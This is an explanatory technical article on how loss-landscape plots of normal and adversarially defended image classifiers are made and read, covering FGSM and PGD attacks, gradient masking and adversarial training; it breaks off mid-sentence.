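# Loss-landscape plots of normal and defended neural networks

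## Loss surfaces, gradient attacks and defended networks

A neural network that classifies images turns pixel values into a probability for each possible label. A small change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can shift most of that probability to a wrong label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Since 2013 they have proposed many defences, which are ways of training or modifying a network to prevent these errors.

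A loss-landscape plot shows how a network's loss, a single number measuring its error, changes as the input changes. Plots of defended networks often look quite different from those of undefended ones, but this does not prove that the defence works. The defence may have removed the adversarial examples, or it may have left them in place and made them harder for the usual attacks to find. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what the surface in the plot represents and how attacks move on it.

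Most of the experiments use image classifiers, and three datasets appear repeatedly: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes).

### One loss, two surfaces

Researchers usually measure the error with the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability $p$ that the network gives to a chosen label:

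$$L = -\ln p$$

Suppose a network labels photographs as either "cat" or "dog" and receives a photograph of a cat. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that label is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.1 it is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The loss depends on the label, so a network with a loss of 0.11 for "cat" has a loss of 2.30 for "dog" on the same photograph.

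Some loss values on the surface show whether the network's prediction is correct. When the loss for the true label is below 0.69, that label has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is correct. With two labels, the prediction becomes wrong as the loss passes 0.69. With ten labels, the loss alone does not show whether the prediction is correct between 0.69 and 2.30 (−ln 0.1). Above 2.30, the true label has less than a tenth of the probability and cannot be the most likely of the ten. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) includes a line at 2.30 in its charts of attack results for this reason.

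The loss depends on the network's weights θ (its adjustable parameters), the input $x$ and the label $y$. Training holds the pictures fixed and changes θ to lower the loss, so it moves through weight space, the set of all possible weight settings. An attack holds θ fixed and changes $x$, so it moves through input space, the set of all possible inputs. For MNIST, input space has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel in a picture. Each space has its own loss surface and gradient. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. A plot can show only a slice of either surface, along one or two directions, and its appearance depends heavily on which directions the researcher picks.

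Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both kinds of movement into one expression:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that gives the highest loss. The defender solves the outer part by finding weights that keep this highest loss low on average over the data.

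### How an attack moves

The set $S$ must be limited because an unrestricted attacker could replace the cat with a dog. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, in a stated measure of size. The most common measure for images is the L∞ norm, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. The permitted inputs form a box around the original image. Papers use different pixel scales, and a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is the same as 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

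The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so a pixel with an entry of +0.2 goes up by ε and one with −3.0 goes down by ε. This makes sense inside a box, because each pixel can change by the full ε regardless of how much the others change. If the loss were linear, no other change within the budget would raise it more.

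The FGSM step is exact for logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, FGSM shifts that sum by $\varepsilon m n$. For 784 pixels and a budget of 0.25, the shift is 196 times that average, though no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after FGSM.

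In a deep network, the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to the height of the surface at the edge of the box. Such a network is made up of separate linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from a picture to its FGSM version passed through many of them. FGSM directions also tended to cross more pieces than random directions did.

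Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and measuring the slope afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value. In the conference version of their paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST within a budget of 0.3. The steps total 0.4, which is enough to get from the centre of the box to its edge and leaves 0.1 for changes of direction.

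*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) states that an idealised PGD with infinitely small steps stops where the gradient is zero, or at the boundary of the budget where the gradient points straight outwards. Either can happen where the loss is well below its maximum in the box. Attackers therefore run PGD from several random points near the picture, a method called random restarts, and keep the best result. How much restarts help depends on the loss surface. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found many widely separated local maxima, all with similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and networks they had trained against PGD, and a network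 with some other defence may have a less regular surface.

### Uphill or downhill

The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, which tries to get any wrong answer and does so by raising the loss for the true label. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong answer. It lowers the loss for that label, so the sign in the formula changes, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, set out:

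$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}}))$$

| Attack | Label in the loss | Direction | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | true label | uphill | local maximum |
| Targeted | chosen wrong label | downhill | local minimum |

With only two labels, the two surfaces carry the same information. Whatever lowers the probability of "cat" raises that of "dog", so a local maximum of the cat loss is a local minimum of the dog loss. With more labels, the surfaces no longer carry the same information, because probability taken from the true label can go to any of the others. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend trying both targeted and untargeted attacks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Untargeted attacks are easier in theory, but in practice targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes succeeds where a single untargeted run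 fails.

Names and formulas in the literature can obscure whether an attack climbs or descends the loss. The name "projected gradient descent" also covers attacks that climb, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) describes targeted attacks but prints the FGSM and PGD formulas with a plus sign in front of the target-label gradient, which would move the input away from the target if applied literally to the usual cross-entropy loss. It is safest to check which label a plotted loss belongs to, because adversarial examples lie on high ground in a plot of the true-label loss but in valleys in a plot of the target-label loss.

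### What a failed attack leaves open

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack. It depends as much on the attack as on the network.

If an attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of 100 pictures, the measured robust accuracy is 60%. The 40 failures are certain, because anyone can feed the altered pictures to the network and check its answers. The other 60 pictures may have no adversarial examples within the budget, or the attack may have missed them. If a second attack breaks only 30 pictures, but ten of those survived the first, the combined robust accuracy is 50%. Further attacks can never raise this figure, so any measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures with no adversarial example within the budget. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no such example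 exists. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs cover only the specific inputs examined, and that the robustness they certify is often far below what the best unproven defences appear to have.

AutoAttack, a test suite from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), uses the same counting rule. It treats a picture as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls it a popular benchmark.

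In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed how loose the bound can be by re-testing several published defences with stronger attacks. One ImageNet defence, which cleaned the picture before classification, had a robust accuracy of 75% in its original evaluation and 0% under their attack. They used the term "obscurity" for the gap between the highest loss within the budget and the loss that a given attack reaches.

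Robust accuracy that barely changes as the attack gets stronger is more reassuring. *MemLoss* (2025) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (one whose training included adversarial examples) with a robust accuracy of 52.23% after 40 PGD steps and 52.10% after 1,000. This rules out the simplest worry, that the attack stopped too soon, but the attack could still have converged to a poor solution.

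### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient does not lead to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term and demonstrated the effect on networks with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first and thereby shrinks the gradients near the training pictures. FGSM had little success when run directly on these networks. The researchers then trained an undefended substitute to imitate the defended network's answers, ran FGSM on the substitute and passed the results to the defended network. This attack succeeded at every setting of the defence, which showed that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples.

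A gradient can be useless because it is close to zero, points in an unhelpful direction or varies too much from one computation to the next. These problems can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in ordinary networks for reading marks on ballots, and traced them to the limits of computer arithmetic. These networks often gave one of their two labels a probability of exactly 1. The loss for that label is then −ln 1 = 0, and the loss surface around the picture is flat to within the computer's precision, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

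Masking was also common among published defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. For instance, where a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, they ran that step as normal but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient.

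Gradient masking remains a problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild a picture before classification. Under a 400-step PGD attack with a large budget, all but one model failed, and the paper attributes that model's apparent robustness to masking. This explanation is reasonable, because a large enough budget lets the attacker turn any picture plain grey, so if a network still scores well, the attack is faulty. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the handling of gradient masking "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers all types of system.

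### Remove, hide or redirect

A defence can remove adversarial examples, make them harder to find, or steer the attacker to points the defender chose. Some defences do more than one of these.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) illustrates removal and hiding with a point, an arrow for the gradient and a decision boundary (the border in input space where the network's answer changes). Removal pushes the boundary further from the point, while hiding leaves the boundary in place and turns the arrow. Gomes also followed the gradient away from CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded the loss for the true label. In undefended networks the loss rose quickly and stayed high, and in defended networks without masking it rose much less. In networks with masked gradients it rose sharply close to the picture and then dropped again, so a one-step attack using its whole budget could jump over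 the spike.

Security engineers would ask how each change affects the attack surface. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The term is unrelated to the loss surface. A classifier's attack surface consists of the altered inputs within the budget that make the network fail, and the ways an attacker can find them.

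Of the three changes, only removal reduces the number of failing inputs. Hiding stops an attacker from using the gradient but leaves the failing inputs where they were. An attacker can still find them by random search, by transfer from a substitute network, or by estimating the slope from the network's outputs alone. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that a failed gradient attack does not mean that the space of adversarial perturbations has shrunk.

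Redirection deliberately adds inputs on which the network fails. Shan and colleagues train a pattern, called a trapdoor, into the network so that attacks converge on it and a separate detector can recognise them. Without the detector, the network has a larger attack surface than before and may still have all its natural weaknesses. Any protection depends on the detector and on attackers reaching the planted weakness first. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the network and its weights but not the training data or the detector.

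## How the loss around an input is plotted

Researchers draw the same basic plot whether a defence removes adversarial examples, hides them or redirects attackers. They take one picture, move away from it in two directions and record the loss at each point. This method leaves many choices open, and some of them can make the same network look flat or steep, smooth or jagged.

### The procedure

The researcher starts with a picture $x$ that the network classifies correctly and its true label $y$, then picks two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$. Each direction is a list of numbers with one entry per pixel, so adding a multiple of it to the picture changes many pixels at once. The height of the surface at the point $(a, b)$ is

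$$Z(a,b) = L(\theta,\; x + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2,\; y)$$

The original picture sits at $a = b = 0$. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, adapted this formula from earlier plots of weight space by moving the input instead of the weights. In pseudocode, with a window of half-width $w$ and pixels on a scale from 0 to 1:

```
g  = gradient of L(x, y) with respect to x
d1 = sign(g)
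d2 = random vector of +1s and -1s
for a in 41 evenly spaced values from -w to w:
    for b in 41 evenly spaced values from -w to w:
        x_new   = clip(x + a*d1 + b*d2, 0, 1)
        Z[a, b] = L(x_new, y)
draw Z as a surface or a heat map
```

Each grid point needs one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. A 41 by 41 grid needs 1,681 forward passes, and the 50 by 50 grid in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) needs 2,500. A 40-step PGD attack on the same picture needs 40 forward passes and 40 gradient computations. The plot takes more computation and still covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. Adding a third direction to the 41 by 41 grid would raise the count to 68,921. Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) usually stop at five directions in *Landscaper*, a software package for plots over weights, because the grid grows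 so quickly.

Plotting the loss of a randomised network takes even more computation, because the same image gives a different loss on each run. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a defence that passes each image through a randomly chosen filter. The paper's plot averages 128 runs at each of 1,681 points, for a total of 215,168 forward passes.

### Choosing the directions

Four pairs of directions are common, and they suit different questions.

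| First direction | Second direction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| signed gradient | random signs | Does the loss keep rising where the gradient points? |
| signed gradient | signed gradient of another network | Does the gradient miss adversarial examples that exist? |
| towards a known adversarial example | random, at right angles to the first | What lies between the picture and a known failure? |
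| random | random | How does the network respond to ordinary noise? |

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) used the sign of the gradient as one direction and a random vector as the other, with each entry +1 or −1 with equal probability. The point $a = ε$, $b = 0$ is exactly the FGSM example, so the plot shows the loss there and at the points between it and the input. In 3,072 dimensions, the random vector is almost at right angles to the signed gradient, with a cosine of typically about 0.02. This pair's weakness is its reliance on the network's gradient. If the defence masks the gradient, both directions are more or less arbitrary, and the plane may contain no adversarial examples even when there are plenty nearby.

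Using a direction from another network avoids this problem. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) plotted the loss of a defended ImageNet network along its own signed gradient and along that of a second network, whose adversarial examples also fooled the first. The plane therefore contains a direction known to fool the defended network, even if that network's own gradient is misleading. If the loss rises higher along the second network's direction than along the defended network's own, its gradient is a poor guide to increasing the loss at that distance.

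The third pair of axes requires a known adversarial example for the image. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, pointed one axis at such an example to see why gradient attacks had trouble reaching it. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) and *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) used the worst change that PGD had found and a random direction. These plots look similar but need more careful reading, because when PGD fails on an image, the worst change it found is only a failed attempt, and the plot shows nothing about adversarial examples that PGD missed.

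*DRIFT* and *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) both plotted the loss along two random directions. Such plots tend to look flat even for undefended networks because networks behave almost linearly along most random directions and are robust to random noise, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains.

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses another combination. Its first direction is the average gradient over ten copies of the picture, each with slight noise added. The second is the ordinary gradient minus its component along the first. The plane therefore contains both the gradient at the picture and the average gradient around it, which is useful if the loss surface has fine wrinkles. On a very smooth surface the two gradients nearly coincide, so the second axis is a small remainder scaled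 up to full length.

### Scale, window and clipping

The scale of the axes depends on the length of the directions. If $d_1$ is a sign vector, moving 8/255 along it changes every pixel value by 8/255. If $d_1$ has a Euclidean length of 1, the same step is spread over all the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the typical change per pixel value is then 8/255 divided by √3,072, or about 0.14/255. Two plots with identical axis labels can therefore cover windows that differ in width by a factor of 55. *DRIFT* uses directions of length 1 and axes that run to 3/255, so the typical pixel value changes by much less than 3/255.

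Even with sign vectors, the perturbation budget does not fill a square window. Where the two vectors have the same sign, a pixel changes by $a + b$, and where they differ it changes by $a - b$. Both kinds of pixel occur in practice, so a point stays within the budget only if

$$|a| + |b| \le ε$$

The points within the attacker's budget form a diamond with half the area of the square plot. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* marks this diamond on its plots. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) runs both axes from −8/255 to 8/255 and describes the points as lying within the budget, but near the corners some pixels change by almost 16/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot reach a peak in the corner of such a plot.

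The width of the window also determines which features are visible. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the same surface twice, once in a wide window and once close to the input image. The loss curved sharply near the image, and the slope there did not match that of the broader surface. A coarse grid over a wide window can easily miss such a feature. For example, 41 evenly spaced points between −16/255 and 16/255 are 0.8/255 apart. The grid in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* runs from 0 to 8/255 in both directions, so the image is at a corner and the plot covers only one of the four quadrants around it.

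Clipping keeps every pixel between black and white, which an attacker must also do. Part of an unclipped surface may describe inputs that are not valid pictures. With clipping, however, the plot no longer shows a flat cut through input space, because some pixels stop moving while others continue. The effect is large on MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues note that more than 80% of the pixels in an average picture are fully black or fully white. A random sign vector pushes about half of these beyond the valid range, and clipping returns them to their original values, so roughly 40% of all pixels do not change. This may explain part of the flatness in an MNIST plot.

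### What the height measures

Most plots use the cross-entropy loss for the true label, but this loss hides a lot of detail when the network is confident. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-label example using logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Each of the nine wrong labels has a logit of 1. As the true label's logit rises from 1 to 5, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.15. As it rises from 5 to 9, the loss falls by only another 0.15. The true label's lead over the others grows by 4 each time, but a plot of the loss would look almost flat over the second half.

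Yu and colleagues therefore plotted the logit margin, which is the true label's logit minus the highest of the others:

$$S(x) = Z_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x)$$

They called the result a decision surface. The margin is positive where the network is right and negative where it is wrong, so the contour at zero is the decision boundary. Plotting the margin instead of the loss also puts adversarial examples at low points rather than high ones. Some papers reverse the sign so that high values are again bad for the defender. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* colours each point by the predicted label instead of plotting a height. This shows where the prediction changes but not the slope that an attack would follow.

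The scale of the logits also affects the plotted loss. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every logit but leaves every predicted label the same. With two labels and logits of 2 and 0, the loss is 0.13 for the leading label and 2.13 for the other. After doubling, these become 0.02 and 4.02. The surface gets flatter where the network is right and steeper where it is wrong, although the adversarial examples are the same. The logit margin also doubles, but its zero contour does not move.

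Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, corrected for differences in logit size in a numerical measure of robustness. They divided the logits by the largest absolute value among them, added 1 to each, and divided each result by the total. Logits of 2 and 0 become 2/3 and 1/3, as do logits of 4 and 0. The same step would help in a plot that compares networks with very different logit sizes.

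The choice of loss can also make a surface look smoother. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) plots the same network, trained on FGSM examples, under two losses. The first is the gap between the highest probability given to a wrong label and the true label's probability. The second adds a term for how far all the probabilities have moved from their original values, and its surface is smoother. An attacker can maximize whichever loss works best, so a jagged surface under one loss does not protect a network whose surface is smooth under another.

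For randomised networks, the researcher must also decide whether to leave the randomness on, fix it or average over it. Zhang and colleagues plotted one network's loss all three ways to find out how much of the roughness came from the randomness.

### Yu and colleagues' decision surfaces

The 2018 paper was an early systematic attempt to relate the shape of these surfaces to robustness. Yu and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one trained normally and the other adversarially. Both had an accuracy of about 90% on unaltered pictures, but under an attack with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the normal network had a robust accuracy of 0% and the adversarially trained one 44.71%. Plots of the loss over the weights looked much the same for both networks, but in plots over the input, the picture sat at the bottom of a narrow, steep valley for the normal network and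 a wide, shallow one for the adversarially trained network.

They then drew attack paths on decision surfaces. They kept one axis fixed and set the other first to a random direction, then to the signed gradient of each of three attack losses. Two of the attacks were untargeted, and one targeted the network's least likely label. The decision boundary was far from the input image along the random direction. It was very close along all three attack directions, in some cases less than one brightness level out of 255 away, even though the losses differed. This is good evidence that the adversarial examples were there before any attack was run, and that a plot along a random direction can miss them.

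On MNIST, the surface of an adversarially trained network stayed nearly flat up to an input change of about 0.3, the largest change allowed in its training. The surface of the ordinary network had sharp peaks, and the network's margin quickly fell below zero.

Yu and colleagues explained the link between flatness and robustness with a second-order approximation of the margin around the picture:

$$S(x+δ) \approx S(x) + J δ + \tfrac{1}{2}\, δ^{\top} H δ$$

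$J$ contains the slope for each pixel, and $H$ contains the curvatures. As far as the approximation holds, the network's answer cannot change if no perturbation within the budget makes the last two terms together outweigh the margin $S(x)$. A network with small slopes and curvatures should therefore be robust. Averaged over 100 MNIST pictures, the absolute slopes added up to about 500 for the ordinary network and about 50 for the adversarially trained one.

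Yu and colleagues proposed these quantities as an indicator of robustness that does not require attacks, but this claim goes further than their evidence. The approximation describes the surface only close to the picture, so a defence that flattened just this area would score well even if adversarial examples remained a little further out. Their own training method, which penalises steep slopes at the training pictures, shows how local the benefit can be. Under a multi-step attack on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell from 54.6% at a perturbation budget of 3 to 20.3% at a budget of 9, while that of adversarial training fell from 64.2% to 41.1%. They acknowledged this limit and attributed it to the approximation. Attacks had also already measured the robustness of the networks in their main plots, so the plots matched known results but did not test whether the method could detect a masked gradient.

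### Comparing a normal and a defended network

A fair comparison uses the same images for both networks, and both should classify them correctly. The plots should cover the same range of actual pixel changes as well as having the same axis labels. They should also share a vertical scale, because plotting software usually stretches each surface to fill its frame, which can make a 0.01 change in loss look as large as a change of 10.

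If two networks have different losses at the centre of the plot, subtracting that loss from each makes them easier to compare. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) did this for plots over weights, using the absolute difference. For plots over inputs, keeping the sign is better, because the absolute difference makes a drop in the loss look like a rise. The original losses are still needed to see where each network starts to fail.

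A single number can support the visual comparison. *Keep It Real*, whose defences compress and rebuild the input image, reports the standard deviation of each loss surface. It was 0.0544 for the plain classifier and 0.3343 and 0.3156 for two versions of the defence. *Keep It Real* interprets the higher values, along with the spikes in the plots, as signs of some gradient masking. However, the standard deviation measures only how much the loss varies, not whether the variation comes from spikes or from a steady slope. A smooth ramp that rises steadily by 1.16 from one side of the window to the other also has a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the plot is still needed to tell the two apart.

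Choosing the directions fairly is harder. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* used the same random directions for every network, which removes one source of difference. Sharing a gradient direction, however, can favour one network. The normal network's gradient points towards its own weaknesses, and a defended network may look flat along that gradient only because its weaknesses lie in other directions. If each network is plotted only along its own gradient, a masked gradient can make the defended network look more robust than it is.

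The solution is to plot each network's loss along both its own gradient and the other network's, which gives four plots for each picture. If the defended network still gives the right answer at the edge of the budget along its own gradient but fails well inside the budget along the normal network's, it has adversarial examples that its own gradient does not point to. If it gives the right answer along both, this is consistent with real robustness, but there may still be adversarial examples outside the two planes.

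The comparison also needs many images, preferably chosen at random before anyone has seen the plots. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* shows only three and describes its own method's surface as "slightly smoother" than those of two alternatives. Three images are weak evidence for such a small difference. It also helps to know what a typical well-defended network's surface looks like, so *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* includes surfaces from the highest-scoring non-random defences on RobustBench, a public ranking.

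Loss plots are especially informative for images on which two attacks disagree. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reports that its best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 61.10% under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under an attack that targeted each wrong label in turn. It plots the loss around four images on which the second attack succeeded and PGD failed, even with 200 steps and 20 restarts. The surfaces were still fairly smooth. The paper calls this "(weak)" evidence against gradient masking, and the caution is justified, because PGD had missed an adversarial example near all four images. The two axes of each plot were the direction of PGD's best attempt and a random direction. Another plot, towards the adversarial example that the second attack found, would have shown the loss surface between the image and the example PGD missed.

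## Adversarial training with one step and with many steps

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have remained effective against strong attacks, so its loss surfaces are a useful reference for judging others. The method attacks each training picture and trains the network to give the altered picture its original label. Training against PGD, which takes many small steps, usually gives a smooth and fairly flat surface. Training against FGSM, which takes a single large step, often produces a network that resists FGSM but fails under PGD, and whose surface has a sharp bump right beside the picture.

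### Training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training works on the min-max expression of Mądry and colleagues by alternating between its inner and outer parts for each batch of pictures:

```
for each batch of pictures x with labels y:
    delta = random starting point within the budget
    repeat k times:
        g     = gradient of L(x + delta, y) with respect to the pixels
        delta = project(delta + alpha * sign(g))
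    change the weights to lower L(x + delta, y)
```

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 within a perturbation limit of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as normal training. Seven steps therefore take about eight times as much and one step about twice as much, which is why researchers keep trying to make one-step training work.

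The last line of the loop treats delta as a constant, although the worst change depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. If delta is the worst change for the current weights, a small weight update that lowers the loss at x + delta also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Real networks meet neither condition, but the loss on PGD examples still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' training runs. If an attack returns a delta far from the maximum, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the update lowers the worst-case loss.

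Their ordinary MNIST network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, and 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, and accuracy under 20 PGD steps was 45.8%. On the training pictures, however, both PGD-trained networks reached a robust accuracy of 100%. A loss plot around a CIFAR-10 training picture would therefore make the network look much more robust than it is on new pictures, so plots should use test pictures.

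The inner maximisation also makes the outer problem harder. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that has a single weight θ, an input $x = 1$ and a loss of $\ln(1 + e^{θx})$. At θ = 0, the slope of this loss with respect to θ is $x/2$. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 picks $x = 0.4$ when θ is negative and $x = 1.6$ when it is positive, so the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ passes zero. With a budget of 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. Liu and colleagues likewise found that larger budgets led to sharper minima in the weight space of deep networks. Adversarial training can thus flatten the loss over inputs while making the loss it minimises over weights rougher, so a plot of one surface does not show the shape of the other.

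### Evidence from random restarts

PGD training depends on PGD finding a change close to the worst one the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five test pictures from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per picture until the loss stopped rising, on both an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one. The runs reached widely separated maxima with similar losses and no outliers, and the final losses were much lower for the PGD-trained network. In a plot of 20 such runs on one CIFAR-10 picture, the loss axis extends to about 80 for the ordinary network and only about 0.3 for the PGD-trained one. At a loss of 0.3, the true label still has a probability of 0.74.

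The distances between the maxima were close to those between random points in the box, and the directions to them were almost at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the adversarial changes pointed against the gradient at the original picture. FGSM could not have found these changes, and a plot that extends only in the direction of the gradient would miss them.

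Mądry and colleagues concluded that the attack problem is tractable, in the sense that gradient ascent from almost any starting point reaches about the same loss. The evidence is good for the ten pictures they studied, but their accuracy figures show that the starting point still mattered for some others. On MNIST, robust accuracy against 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20. For nearly 3% of the digits, the first run failed to cross the decision boundary but a later one did. A small difference in loss is enough to cause this when the maximum lies close to the boundary.

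### A comparison from particle physics

Researchers have also compared normal and adversarial training outside image recognition. Particle collisions produce sprays of particles called jets, and physicists use neural networks to identify the type of quark that produced each jet. They train these networks on simulated collisions, which differ slightly from what a real detector records. Stein (2023), in *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, examined whether adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to these differences.

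Stein picked one jet at random from data that neither network had seen in training. The plot's axes were two of the jet's features, including its pseudorapidity, which describes its angle to the beam. Stein varied each feature by up to half a standard deviation in both directions and computed both networks' loss at every point on a 500 by 500 grid. The normally trained network's loss changed with both features. The adversarially trained network's loss hardly changed with pseudorapidity, so its surface was flatter, but its loss was also generally higher. A plot that subtracts each network's loss at the centre would hide this higher loss.

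Unlike the axes of many image plots, these axes have a physical meaning and do not depend on either network's gradient. They also suit Stein's purpose, because there is no reason to expect simulation errors to point in the direction that is worst for a particular network. The response to ordinary shifts in a feature therefore matters more than the response to an attacker. Stein cites earlier work which found that adversarially trained networks also did better when the inputs were shifted systematically or blurred with random noise.

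The plot is much weaker evidence about attacks. It covers one jet and two features, which Stein notes may not be the most informative for telling jets apart. The adversarial training also used FGSM, and any damage from one-step training would lie mainly along the FGSM direction. That direction changes all the features at once, so a plane through two features does not contain it.

### The bump beside the picture

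The plots of Tramèr and colleagues do include that direction. They plotted an ImageNet network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on one-step adversarial examples, and its loss curved sharply near the input image. They found the same curvature in an MNIST network they had trained themselves on FGSM examples.

Three measurements on the ImageNet network support the plots. On 1,000 random pictures, a one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an undefended network of the same design, but only 7% after one-step training. The cosine between the changes the two attacks made to a picture fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the attacks pointed in almost unrelated directions. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which rules out the explanation that the surface was too flat for an attack to follow.

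The error rates show how misleading the gradient had become. The attack budget was 16/256, and the transferred attack used the gradient of a third network, Inception v4.

| Attack | Error, undefended network | Error, one-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

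Against the trained network, the one-step attack raised the error by less than five percentage points over the error on unaltered pictures. A transferred attack, which doesn't use the network's gradient, raised it more. The last attack in the table uses half of the allowed change for a random step and the other half for a gradient step from the new point. It was much more effective than a full gradient step from the original picture. It was also more effective than two gradient steps, although two gradient steps worked better on the undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the trained network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

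They explain this surface through the training objective. One-step training lowers the loss at the FGSM example, $x_{\text{FGSM}}$, and there are two ways to make that loss small. The network can become robust, so that the loss is low everywhere within the budget. Or it can reach what they call a degenerate minimum, where the FGSM example is harmless but a much worse one exists nearby:

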